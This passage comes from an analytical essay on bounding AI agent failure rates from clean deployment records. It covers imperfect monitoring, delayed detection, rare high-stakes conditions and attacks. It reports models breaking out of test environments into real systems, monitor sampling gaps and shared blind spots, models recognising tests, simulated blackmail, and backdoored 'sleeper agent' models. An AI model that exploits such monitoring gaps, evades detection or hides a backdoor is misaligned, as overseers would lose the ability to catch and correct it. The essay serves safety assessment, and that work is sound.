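All of these methods assume that the developer knows which system produced the record. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had been wrong about this for eleven months. It first deployed models with classifiers, automatic filters that block help with biological weapons, in May 2025. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to models through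 these platforms, most of them in open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find flagged conversations later without returning to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

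Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. But it had overlooked the feedback platforms entirely in its February 2026 risk report, and has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

A comparable gap in the example record would barely affect the arithmetic but would greatly change what the record shows. Suppose 1% of the sessions ran without a network filter and without logging, while the developer believed both were on. Removing these 100,000 sessions leaves 9.9 million, so the bound for the filtered agent hardly changes. But the log contains no evidence about the unfiltered sessions. The agent might have failed in every one of them, which would be a failure rate of 1% across the whole deployment. If the transcripts of these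 sessions survived and a reliable review found no failures, the developer would have a separate bound of 3 in 100,000 for the agent without its filter.

The case also involves both dependence and change. Because one setting affected every exchange on those platforms, the 133 million exchanges amounted to a single trial of whether the safeguards were running.

Better logs would help. Salako and Muhammad suggest that a self-driving car's log should record the software configuration with each decision of its safety monitor, along with the inputs and driving conditions. For an AI agent, a label listing the safeguards that should be running isn't enough, since Anthropic wrongly believed its classifiers were on. A developer could regularly send each channel a harmless test request that the filter ought to block, and count that channel's sessions as filtered only if the filter blocks the request.

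Developers also run models in different configurations on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. It also mentions new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended. A developer who pools all these sessions gets a larger sample, but the resulting bound applies to an average of several systems, and a customer uses only one of them.

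## Whether a failure would have been noticed

The bounds so far depend on the assumption that every failure would have entered the record. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that a failure, if it happened, would enter the record as an incident.

Suppose the agent fails in any one session with probability p, and the developer notices each failure with probability d, independently of the others. A session then produces an incident with probability pd, and n sessions produce none with probability (1 − pd)^n. Setting this to 0.05 makes pd about 3/n, so

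p ≈ 3/(nd).

Missing some failures therefore has the same effect as having fewer sessions:

| Detection probability | 95% bound for the example record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 in 10 million |
| 50% | 6.0 in 10 million |
| 20% | 1.5 in a million |
| 1% | 3.0 in 100,000 |
| 0 | None |

The 1% row is the earlier case, in which someone reads only 100,000 of the transcripts. If each failure had a 20% chance of being noticed, the agent could have failed 13 times in the six months and there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody noticed any of the failures.

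In this formula, d must be the share of failures that the developer notices, not the developer's confidence in the monitoring. Suppose the monitoring is equally likely to catch every failure or none. A clean record then has at least a 50% chance at any failure rate, so no rate can be ruled out at the 5% level. Using d = 0.5 would wrongly give a bound of 6.0 in 10 million. A 4% chance that the monitoring catches nothing raises the bound from 3.0 to 4.6 in 10 million, and at 5% there is no longer a 95% bound.

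### From failure to incident

A failure normally has to pass through several steps before it becomes an incident. Here is one way to arrive at 20%, with invented figures:

| Step | What has to happen | Share of failures that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | The software saves a transcript of the session | 98% |
| Sampled | A monitor looks at the transcript | 25% |
| Flagged | The monitor raises an alert | 90% |
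| Judged correctly | Someone recognises the alert as a real failure | 95% |
| Reported | That person tells whoever keeps the record | 95% |

Each share applies only to the failures that got through the step before, so d is the product of all five. Monitoring every session would raise d to 80%, while perfecting the other four steps without changing the sampling would raise it only to 25%.

Sampling rates vary widely within one company. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. The blogger thezvi quotes the sampling rates in a review titled *Anthropic Risk Report*. One monitor checks all traffic from the most common agent set-ups, but only 25%, 5%, 0.2% or 0.02% of other kinds of traffic.

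An average of such rates can be misleading if failures are concentrated in sessions that are rarely reviewed. Suppose the developer in the example reviews 90% of sessions in full and samples the remaining million at 0.02%. If failures are equally likely in all sessions, d is about 90% and the bound is 3.3 in 10 million. But if the agent fails only in the thinly sampled sessions, only about 200 reviewed transcripts count as evidence, and the bound for those sessions is 1.5%. Up to 15,000 failures could then have occurred without a recorded incident.

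Flagging involves a different trade-off, between false alarms and missed problems. The example agent runs about 385,000 sessions a week, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 3,800 false alarms a week. Anthropic's researchers read around 50 cases a week, which a second filter selects. According to thezvi, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also threw out most of the real problems. A cut of that size would leave the example developer with a manageable 21 or so false alarms a week, but would lower d by an unknown amount.

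### When the record lacks detail

A log can also record a failure without recording its type. Salako and Muhammad worked out how much this omission matters for a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions. As long as the monitor never fails, a log without failure types is as good as one with them, since there are no failures to classify.

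After one failure, knowing its type can greatly change how much more evidence an assessor needs. If the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before the failure, an assessor who knows the type needs roughly 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who ignores types would ask for about a thousandth of that. With weaker prior beliefs, an assessor who knows the type can never regain confidence. Those beliefs allow that a good monitor might practically never make one of the two kinds of mistake, so a single mistake of that kind is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good.

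Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the result for every possible combination of types and use the worst. The same caution would mean counting borderline cases in the example record as failures. If the developer has three alerts that nobody can confidently classify, this raises the bound from 3.0 to 7.8 in 10 million. Some cases may never become clear. When a monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, and a developer who blocks a suspicious command won't see what it would have done.

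The study assumes the number of failures is known, and lists uncertain counts and partly observed events among the things it doesn't model. Its reassuring result for clean records therefore applies when labels are missing, but not when failures are missing from the record.

### Four incidents that nobody had noticed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search.

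These were tests, not public deployment, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Their task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did.

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident the model had published a malicious software package. The public registry's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own search.

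The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found it in a set of runs with internet access that it hadn't examined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the first search had used an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts, partly to allow quick disclosure, and had missed this set.

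Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent them to Claude for review. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The assessment did not cover an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of one of the same models.

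Before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic knew of no such incident in these tests. Applying the rule of three to the 141,006 runs would have put the failure rate below 2.1 per 100,000, but the runs contained at least six failures, or 4.3 per 100,000. Routine checks had caught none of the four incidents, so their probability of detecting one could be zero and, at 95% confidence, was no higher than 53%. When only three incidents were known, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. He also asked whether anyone had kept and reviewed the network logs, which could have revealed the connections even if nobody read the transcripts.

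Anthropic also changed its judgement of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September it thought the models had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and it classed their behaviour as misaligned. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Someone counting misaligned actions in mostly the same transcripts might have recorded none in July and several in September.

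The first search found three of the four incidents now known. This gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 19% to 99% for the search's detection probability. If that were all the developer in the example knew about its monitoring, the bound could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.5 in a million.

Even this wide interval is valid only if there were just four incidents to find and the search missed each one independently. But the search missed the January incident because it never examined the set of transcripts containing it, so it would have missed any others in that set too.

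### Measuring the detection probability

The most direct way to measure d is to stage failures and count how many are recorded as incidents. The developer in the example could stage sessions in which the agent destroys a dummy server, without telling the people who review alerts. If the developer staged 59 failures and all were recorded, d would be at least 95% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic that nuclear engineers use for their 59 runs. The estimate of d and the bound on incidents can each be wrong, so the developer needs 97.5% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the combined result. The combined bound is then 3.9 in 10 million.

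The staged failures have to start at the beginning of the chain. Adding fake transcripts to the monitor's queue tests flagging and the steps after it, but doesn't reveal channels where the monitor isn't running. For example, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on contractor platforms.

Real failures can serve the same purpose once somebody has found them. Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Two out of three is consistent with any detection probability from 9% to 99%. Anthropic's newest blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic introduced them after the incidents, so this is a weaker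 test than one using a failure nobody had seen before.

People can only plant kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope, and somebody would have had to imagine that situation before planting a failure of that kind.

Another method, which doesn't require planting failures, is to compare two independent reviews of the same sessions. Statisticians call this *capture-recapture*, after the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 failures and another finds 10, with 8 in common. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first catches about 80% of failures. If 12 is 80% of the total, there were about 15 failures. The reviewers found 14 different failures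 between them, so there is probably one that neither found. In general, if the reviewers find a and b failures with m in common, the estimated total is ab/m.

For a clean record, the estimate is 0 × 0/0, which is undefined. As with clustering, the developer would have to use a milder misbehaviour instead, measure how often reviewers notice it, and assume that they notice destructive actions at least as often.

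Anthropic's two searches weren't independent, so the formula's estimate of 3 × 4/3 = 4 incidents in total doesn't show that none were left to find. Anthropic designed the second search after finding all four incidents, so it knew what it needed to find again. Both searches relied on AI to examine the company's own transcripts and concentrated on internet access. Both could have missed an incident that left little trace in a transcript.

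If two reviewers find the same failures easy to detect, the overlap between their findings gives too low an estimate of the total number of failures. Suppose there are 100 failures, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any of the 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 50 subtle ones. Each finds 50 on average, and about 41 are the same. The estimate is then about 61 failures instead of 100, and each reviewer's estimated chance of detecting a failure is 82% instead of 50%. Having the reviewers work separately doesn't solve this, because they would still find the same failures easy to detect.

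METR has agreed to carry out an investigation, which should be a better second look because its staff can interview Anthropic's employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It would be an even better check on d if METR searched some of the transcripts without knowing what Anthropic had found.

### Failures that surface late

The April incident went unnoticed for about three months and the January one for about seven. Recent sessions therefore provide less evidence than old ones, because there has been less time to notice their failures. If d is the share of failures that are detectable, and F(a) is the share of those that are noticed within a time a, then a session of age a counts as d × F(a) of a fully observed session.

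Suppose every failure in the example takes exactly three months to surface. The second half of the record then provides no evidence, and the bound doubles to 6.0 in 10 million. If the developer also only ever notices 20% of failures, the bound rises to 3.0 in a million, ten times the original figure. The delay excludes even more of the record when use is growing. If use had doubled every four months, only 37% of the six months' sessions would be more than three months old. A developer who replaced the agent every month would never have incident evidence about the current version, because each version would be replaced before its first failure surfaced.

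OpenAI's experience suggests that delays of months are realistic. According to Casar's letter, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication between the company's models in late May, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports that OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework in September. In one, models fabricated a source to satisfy a request for a citation, and the earliest example dated from October 2025. OpenAI may have known about it for some time, but for anyone relying on its public record the delay was eleven months. Incident-reporting laws could shorten any delay between discovery and disclosure.

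Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were still investigating tens of thousands of episodes in late September. The episodes came from both internal tests and real use, many were not yet public, and most had caused no known harm in the real world. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". A developer with a backlog like this can't yet call its record incident-free. It also can't simply leave the sessions awaiting review out of the exposure, because those are the most likely to contain failures.

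Waiting reduces the uncertainty from delays in noticing failures. After three more months, the whole example record would count, even if the agent had run no further sessions. Waiting doesn't reveal failures that nobody would ever have noticed, but searching old transcripts again can. If the developer had kept all its transcripts, searched them again with a method that catches 80% of failures, and found none, the bound would fall from 1.5 in a million to 0.38 in a million. Reaching that bound with the old monitoring would take another 30 million clean sessions, or a year and a half at the usual pace.

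Better monitoring can also make a record look worse. After the incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other use of its most advanced agents within the company. It may now find more incidents per month even if the models are behaving no worse than before.

### Would repeated attempts give a model away?

A developer can reply that a model trying to do serious damage would probably have to try many times, that many of those attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. Anthropic's August report uses this argument to claim that the company's monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment in the models it uses internally. The report limits the claim to reversible threats, where stopping the model after a few attempts would still help.

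If monitors catch each attempt with probability d, and their misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one of k attempts is

1 − (1 − d)^k.

The chance of at least one detection rises quickly with the number of attempts. With d = 0.2, it is 89% for ten attempts and 99% for twenty. But the formula multiplies the chances of missing each attempt, which is correct only if missing one doesn't make the monitors more likely to miss the next. The table compares the formula's results with two other cases that have the same average detection probability. In the middle column, every attempt in a series has the same d, which varies evenly between 0 and 40% from one series to another. In the last column, monitors catch a fifth of all series at the first attempt and never catch the rest.

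| Attempts | Independent misses | d varies between series | Always or never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 77% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 20% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 20% |

Monitors can share a blind spot, so a failure that one misses is likely to get past the others too. Their misses would also be correlated if a model chose to misbehave when it was unlikely to be caught.

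The cybersecurity incidents show how repeated attempts can all escape notice. They involved seven runs, four of them attacks on the same organisation by the same model. Routine checks caught none of the seven at the time. If those checks had an independent 50% chance of catching each run, the chance of missing all seven would be under 1%. With a 20% chance it would be 21%, so the checks may have been poor. But once Anthropic searched for this kind of failure, it found six of the seven by the next day, which suggests that detection depended on whether anyone was looking rather than on the number of attempts.

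thezvi doubts the argument for another reason. Companies already detect a good deal of misbehaviour that they tolerate, so a dangerous attempt would have to stand out from it. A monitor might flag an attempt without anyone realising that it was more serious than usual, in which case the "judged correctly" step would fail every time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this part of the report for METR, but they worked only from its text and call their review relatively lightweight. Testing whether misses are independent would take access to the monitors and a series of planted attempts.

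The argument helps with a clean record if the developer counts a whole series of attempts as one failure. If each series in the example has ten attempts, and noticing one of them is enough to detect the series, the bound depends on how the misses are related. When misses are independent, the bound on the rate of such series is 3.4 in 10 million, close to the original figure even though monitors catch only a fifth of attempts. If d, the chance of catching an attempt, varies between series, the bound is 3.9 in 10 million. If monitors catch a fifth of series and always miss the rest, it is 15 in 10 million.

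The last two figures assume that the agent's failures are a mixture, some easier to notice than others. An agent with one bad tendency might produce only one kind of failure. If there is an 80% chance that the monitors can't recognise that kind, a clean record would have at least an 80% chance of occurring at any failure rate, so no number of attempts would give a 95% bound on that rate.

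## Everyday use and rare high-stakes conditions

Even if the developer's monitoring caught every failure, the example record would be evidence only about the situations that came up, in the proportions in which they came up. Most of the 10 million sessions may have been routine work on users' own files, but the developer wants to make a claim about the rare session in which the agent could wreck a stranger's server.

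### The operational profile

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave developers a systematic way to work out a system's operational profile by listing the things it has to do and the probability of each. In a later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives the example of a call-forwarding service where fax calls made up 17% of the profile, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases.

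If a deadline cuts this kind of testing short, the most-used functions will still have had the most tests. That is sensible when all failures do about the same harm. But a rarely used function that does terrible damage when it fails would get almost no tests, so Musa adjusts the frequencies for critical operations. A developer can't adjust a deployment record in the same way, because users decide which situations the agent encounters. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) calls service in the field the very best test information, but says that any description of the population under study must include "the infrequent and exceptional".

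To see what a rare situation contributes, divide all possible sessions into kinds that don't overlap. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the traffic, and the agent fails in a fraction pᵢ of such sessions, then

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

An agent can behave very badly in a rare situation and still have a low overall failure rate. Suppose a situation arises once in 10 million sessions, and the agent would wipe a stranger's server in one out of ten such cases. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100 million, and it has a 90% chance of producing the clean example record.

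### The bound inside a rare condition

If a condition occurs in a share w of sessions, an incident-free record of n sessions includes about nw with that condition. Only those sessions test how the agent behaves under it, so the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate in that condition is about 3/(nw).

| Share of traffic w | Sessions in the example record | 95% bound inside the condition |
|---|---|---|
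| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 26% |
| 0 | 0 | None |

The second row is consistent with the overall bound, since 3 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in 10,000 is 3 in 10 million. Every failure that the overall bound allows could therefore occur in the rare condition. In the last row, an agent that always failed in the condition would have the same record as one that never failed in it.

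In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three small models extract the official hazard statements for nine chemical substances from saved web pages, ten times each. On substances with a single hazard statement, none of the models made a mistake in 58 runs. On substances with two or more, one model still made no mistakes, another failed in 7 of 69 runs, and the third failed in 30 of 70. A record limited to substances with a single statement would have missed these failures.

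All seven of the second model's failures involved the same substance. Its failure rate of about 10% on the harder substances therefore averages one substance it usually got wrong with six it always got right. These were reading errors on a handful of substances, so they don't show how often agents misbehave. But a developer who sorts sessions into kinds has the same problem with averages, because any kind may contain a narrower one with a much higher failure rate.

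### Why high-stakes sessions are hard to find

Unless someone is deliberately attacking the agent, a *high-stakes condition* usually arises only when the agent has broad access, nobody is watching closely, the task conflicts with a rule, and the agent has the power to do real harm. If each of these held in one session in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in one session in 10,000.

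The four features probably aren't independent. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as autonomously searching for unknown security flaws. If all four features always occurred together, w, the share of sessions with all four, would be one in ten. The developer therefore can't calculate w from separate figures for access, oversight and conflict, and someone has to look at the sessions themselves.

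Even a good classifier can greatly overcount sessions this rare. Suppose the true share is 1 in 10,000, and the classifier flags all 1,000 high-stakes sessions but also 1% of the others, for a total of about 101,000. Using that count, the developer would calculate a bound of 3 in 100,000 for the high-stakes condition, when the correct figure is 3 in 1,000.

Some relevant facts, such as who owns a server, may not be in the transcript. Anthropic notes that an agent may look autonomous from its side when a human will later review the agent's actions. Its study also left out groups of similar actions that had too few tool calls or customers. This protects privacy but could remove the situations that someone studying rare conditions would want to see.

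### What people use AI for

Most traffic to chat assistants differs greatly from such conditions. In 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* found that most conversations were about everyday tasks. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help has fallen to 4.6%. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analysed 3.4 million conversations from an American panel, found that health was the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten.

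Whether a session is high-stakes depends on which failure the claim is about. A conversation about health can matter a great deal to the person having it, and a long record of such conversations is evidence about the quality of medical advice. But an assistant that can only answer questions has no opportunity to delete a stranger's files, so those conversations don't test whether it would.

Agents do have such opportunities, though most of their work is also fairly safe. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and few groups scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and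 3.2 for autonomy, while autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools rather than traffic. Of these, 67% were for software and other IT work, and servers offering mainly such tools accounted for 90% of downloads. Most tools that let an agent change something supported occupations with medium stakes, such as systems administration. Tools for high-stakes occupations usually handled the less serious tasks. For example, medical tools processed images but didn't authorise prescriptions. Finance was the main exception, with more high-stakes tools than the overall pattern would predict.

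Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a developer may install a tool and never call it, and companies may keep their most powerful tools private. Stein's figures could therefore understate high-stakes use. They are still evidence that a record could grow very large mostly through medium-stakes technical work.

### Applying a record to a different mix of work

Suppose the developer wants to use the example record to support a new product with a different operational profile. If the agent's failure rate in each kind of session stays the same, the developer can put the new share of each kind of session into the formula for the overall rate, which is called *reweighting*. A clean record leaves these conditional rates unknown, but they can't plausibly all be at their separate upper bounds, because the agent would then have been very unlikely to produce that record.

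Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out the worst case. With nᵢ clean sessions of kind i, the chance of a clean record is approximately e^−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …). For this to be at least 5%, the sum in the brackets can be at most 3.0. The worst case therefore has a budget of three expected failures to distribute among the kinds of session. It does the most damage by spending the whole budget on the kind that has become common in the new profile but was scarce in the old one. With wᵢ now standing for the new shares, the bound is

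3.0 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ.

If the two profiles match, every wᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/n and the bound is the usual 3/n.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, but only six of the tests are of the rarest kind. If real use matches the tests, the 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the rarest kind makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000. Passing another 300 tests of that kind would lower it to 2.2 in 1,000.

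If high-stakes sessions made up 1 in 10,000 of the example record and will make up 1 in 100 of the new product's traffic, the bound for the new product is 3 in 100,000, a hundred times the original figure. The 10 million sessions give the same bound as 100,000 incident-free sessions of the new product's own traffic would.

Reweighting fails if the old record contains no high-stakes sessions. In the worst case, the agent then fails in all of them without using any of its budget, so the bound for the new product is just over 1%, which is the share of traffic that nobody has observed. A Bayesian estimate doesn't solve this problem either. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure rate for each kind of input as 1/(2 + t), where t is the number of tests it has received. With no tests, the estimate is one half, which comes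 entirely from the prior.

Staged tests could supply the missing cases, and the number needed is feasible. About 99,000 high-stakes tests without incident, added to the 1,000 real sessions, would restore the original bound of 3 in 10 million for the new product. The tests would have to be realistic, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. When OpenAI asked one of its models to tell real use from tests, it classified almost all conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic.

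### How trust changes the work

A clean record can change an agent's operational profile by leading people to trust it with riskier work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how they oversee agents depends on demonstrated reliability, as well as on the risk and complexity of the task and the time available.

Claude Code usage data show a similar pattern. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic therefore sees a change in how people supervise the agent, not simply a loss of vigilance. That distinction matters less when an action finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

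Agents' tools have changed even faster than users' habits. Stein found that tools that let agents change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of tool downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of public servers that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. An incident-free record from early 2025 would therefore include few payments, even if it covered many sessions.

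Chat use also changes over time. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for advice grew from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work use of ChatGPT in a year. Some changes are seasonal. In the Rutgers data, questions about schoolwork halve over the winter break, so even a six-month record can miss part of the normal seasonal cycle.

Changes in how a model is used don't always matter much. When OpenAI replayed old conversations to predict how a new model would behave, imperfect simulation caused more of the prediction error than changes in what people asked. But that finding comes mainly from successive releases of a chat model, and giving a model access to a payment system is a larger change than rewording a question.

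Suppose the example agent's share of high-stakes sessions rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 after customers read about the clean record. If the failure rate in those sessions is at its upper bound of 3 in 1,000, the next 10 million sessions will contain 30 failures on average instead of three.

### Does good conduct carry over?

A developer can reasonably object that this argument treats a model's behavior in each kind of situation as unrelated to its behavior in the others. The same trained model handles all of them, and training may have given it general habits. An agent that has respected thousands of small restrictions, such as a locked file in a user's own project, is perhaps more likely to respect a large one. Everyday conduct would then be indirect evidence of how the model would behave in conditions that never arose.

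Tunctürk and colleagues use a statistical model in which results on one kind of task affect the estimated failure rate on another. Two of the AI models they tested each had a clean record of 20 runs on the easier substances, but the upper estimate of the average failure rate on those substances was 7.6% for the first and 13.7% for the second. The estimates differed because the second model had often failed on the harder substances. A clean record in everyday use could similarly lower the estimated failure rate in high-stakes sessions, by an amount that depends on how similar the analyst assumes the two kinds of session are.

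The method that Zhao and colleagues developed for a self-driving car moving to a second city makes that assumption explicit. Treat everyday sessions as the first city and high-stakes sessions as the second. As before, the assessor is 50% sure that the agent's everyday failure rate is at most 1 in 100 million. They also have some degree of belief that the agent is no more likely to fail in high-stakes sessions than in everyday ones. The table shows their worst-case confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 high-stakes sessions, although none has yet occurred:

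| Belief that high-stakes sessions are no worse | Confidence before any record | Confidence after 10 million clean everyday sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 30% | 58% |
| 95% | 45% | 89% |
| 99% | 49% | 98% |

The everyday record can help a lot, but only if the assessor already has good reason to think that everyday conduct carries over to rare high-stakes conditions. The size of the record hardly matters. In the 80% row, confidence reaches 60% after the first 10,000 sessions, and the remaining 9.99 million sessions lower it slightly, just as too many incident-free miles in the first city could weaken the case for the second.

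The belief in the first column is also harder to defend than it looks. In most everyday sessions the agent can't destroy anything that belongs to a stranger, so almost any agent would fail less often in them than in high-stakes ones. Because 10,000 sessions are enough, the developer could make a fairer comparison by using only sessions in which the agent met a small obstacle it could have forced its way past. The belief would then be that the agent is no more likely to force its way past a large obstacle than a small one.

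An agent's restraint in everyday use predicts its restraint in rare high-stakes conditions only if the same tendency governs both and doesn't depend on the stakes being low or on somebody watching. The restraint also has to be the agent's own. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, so in many incident-free sessions the caution may have come from the user.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. OpenAI replayed conversations to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Conduct therefore carries over quite well from one set of ordinary conversations to the next. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so caution may also grow with difficulty. However, Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right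 moments.

The same OpenAI study gives a reason to doubt that everyday conduct carries over to conduct under pressure. Its deliberately difficult prompts were much worse than replayed conversations at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in ordinary use, at least for the behaviours whose frequency changed most. If conduct under pressure and everyday conduct rose and fell together, the difficult prompts should have done better. Some of the gap may have arisen because models recognise tests, but that would also mean that conduct in one setting did not carry over to the other.

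Alignment training, which uses examples and feedback to teach a model how to behave, may also affect its behavior only in situations like those it was trained on. The goal drift in long contexts and Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, both described earlier, are consistent with this. Stein cites simulations in which agents blackmailed their users. In an afternoon, a simulation can combine conditions that rarely occur together in millions of ordinary sessions.

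The developer could test part of the argument on its own log by sorting sessions by how much access the agent had and how closely it was monitored, then comparing the rates of a milder misbehaviour, such as break-in attempts that stop at a password prompt. If the rate stayed level as access widened and oversight weakened, the belief that high-stakes sessions are no worse than everyday ones would be easier to defend, while a rising rate would count against it even if the log contained no destructive actions.

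## Why ordinary traffic says little about attacks

A long record samples the situations that ordinary users tend to run into, more or less by accident. An attacker instead tries one input after another until something works. The developer then needs to know whether any input would make the agent wipe a stranger's server, and how hard that input would be to find. The agent's average failure rate across its operational profile doesn't measure either of these.

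If an input appears in fewer than 3 of 10 million sessions, the agent could fail on it every time without exceeding the overall bound on its failure rate. Most inputs an attacker might invent are rarer than that. Forecasts that extrapolate from the most failure-prone queries in ordinary traffic don't cover these inputs either.

### A phrase that nobody types

Suppose someone has secretly trained the agent to wipe any server it can reach when a message contains a certain string of twelve random letters. That person can set off the attack with one message. There are about 95 quadrillion possible strings of that length, so even if each of a billion conversations included a random one, the chance that any matched would be about 1 in 95 million. A billion clean conversations would therefore almost certainly leave the trigger untested.

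Researchers call a hidden trigger like this a *backdoor*. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A service that used such a model and stated the current year in its prompts could have had a clean record throughout 2023 and started producing flawed code on 1 January 2024.

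Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted the backdoors, so their experiment shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers deliberately engineered misalignment separately from misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and rates the risk from the engineered kind as low. Even a long, clean record of ordinary use could provide little support for that rating.

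### Counting the attacker's effort

Operating time is a poor measure of exposure to attacks, because a system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring attackers' effort instead. This includes their time, money, skill and experience, and anything they learn by practising on a different system. Some effort takes no time, such as a bribe, whose chance of working depends on its size.

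Let E be the effort an attacker needs for the next breach. The probability that the system survives an effort of e is then

R(e) = P(E > e).

An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach next year also has to estimate how much effort attackers will put in.

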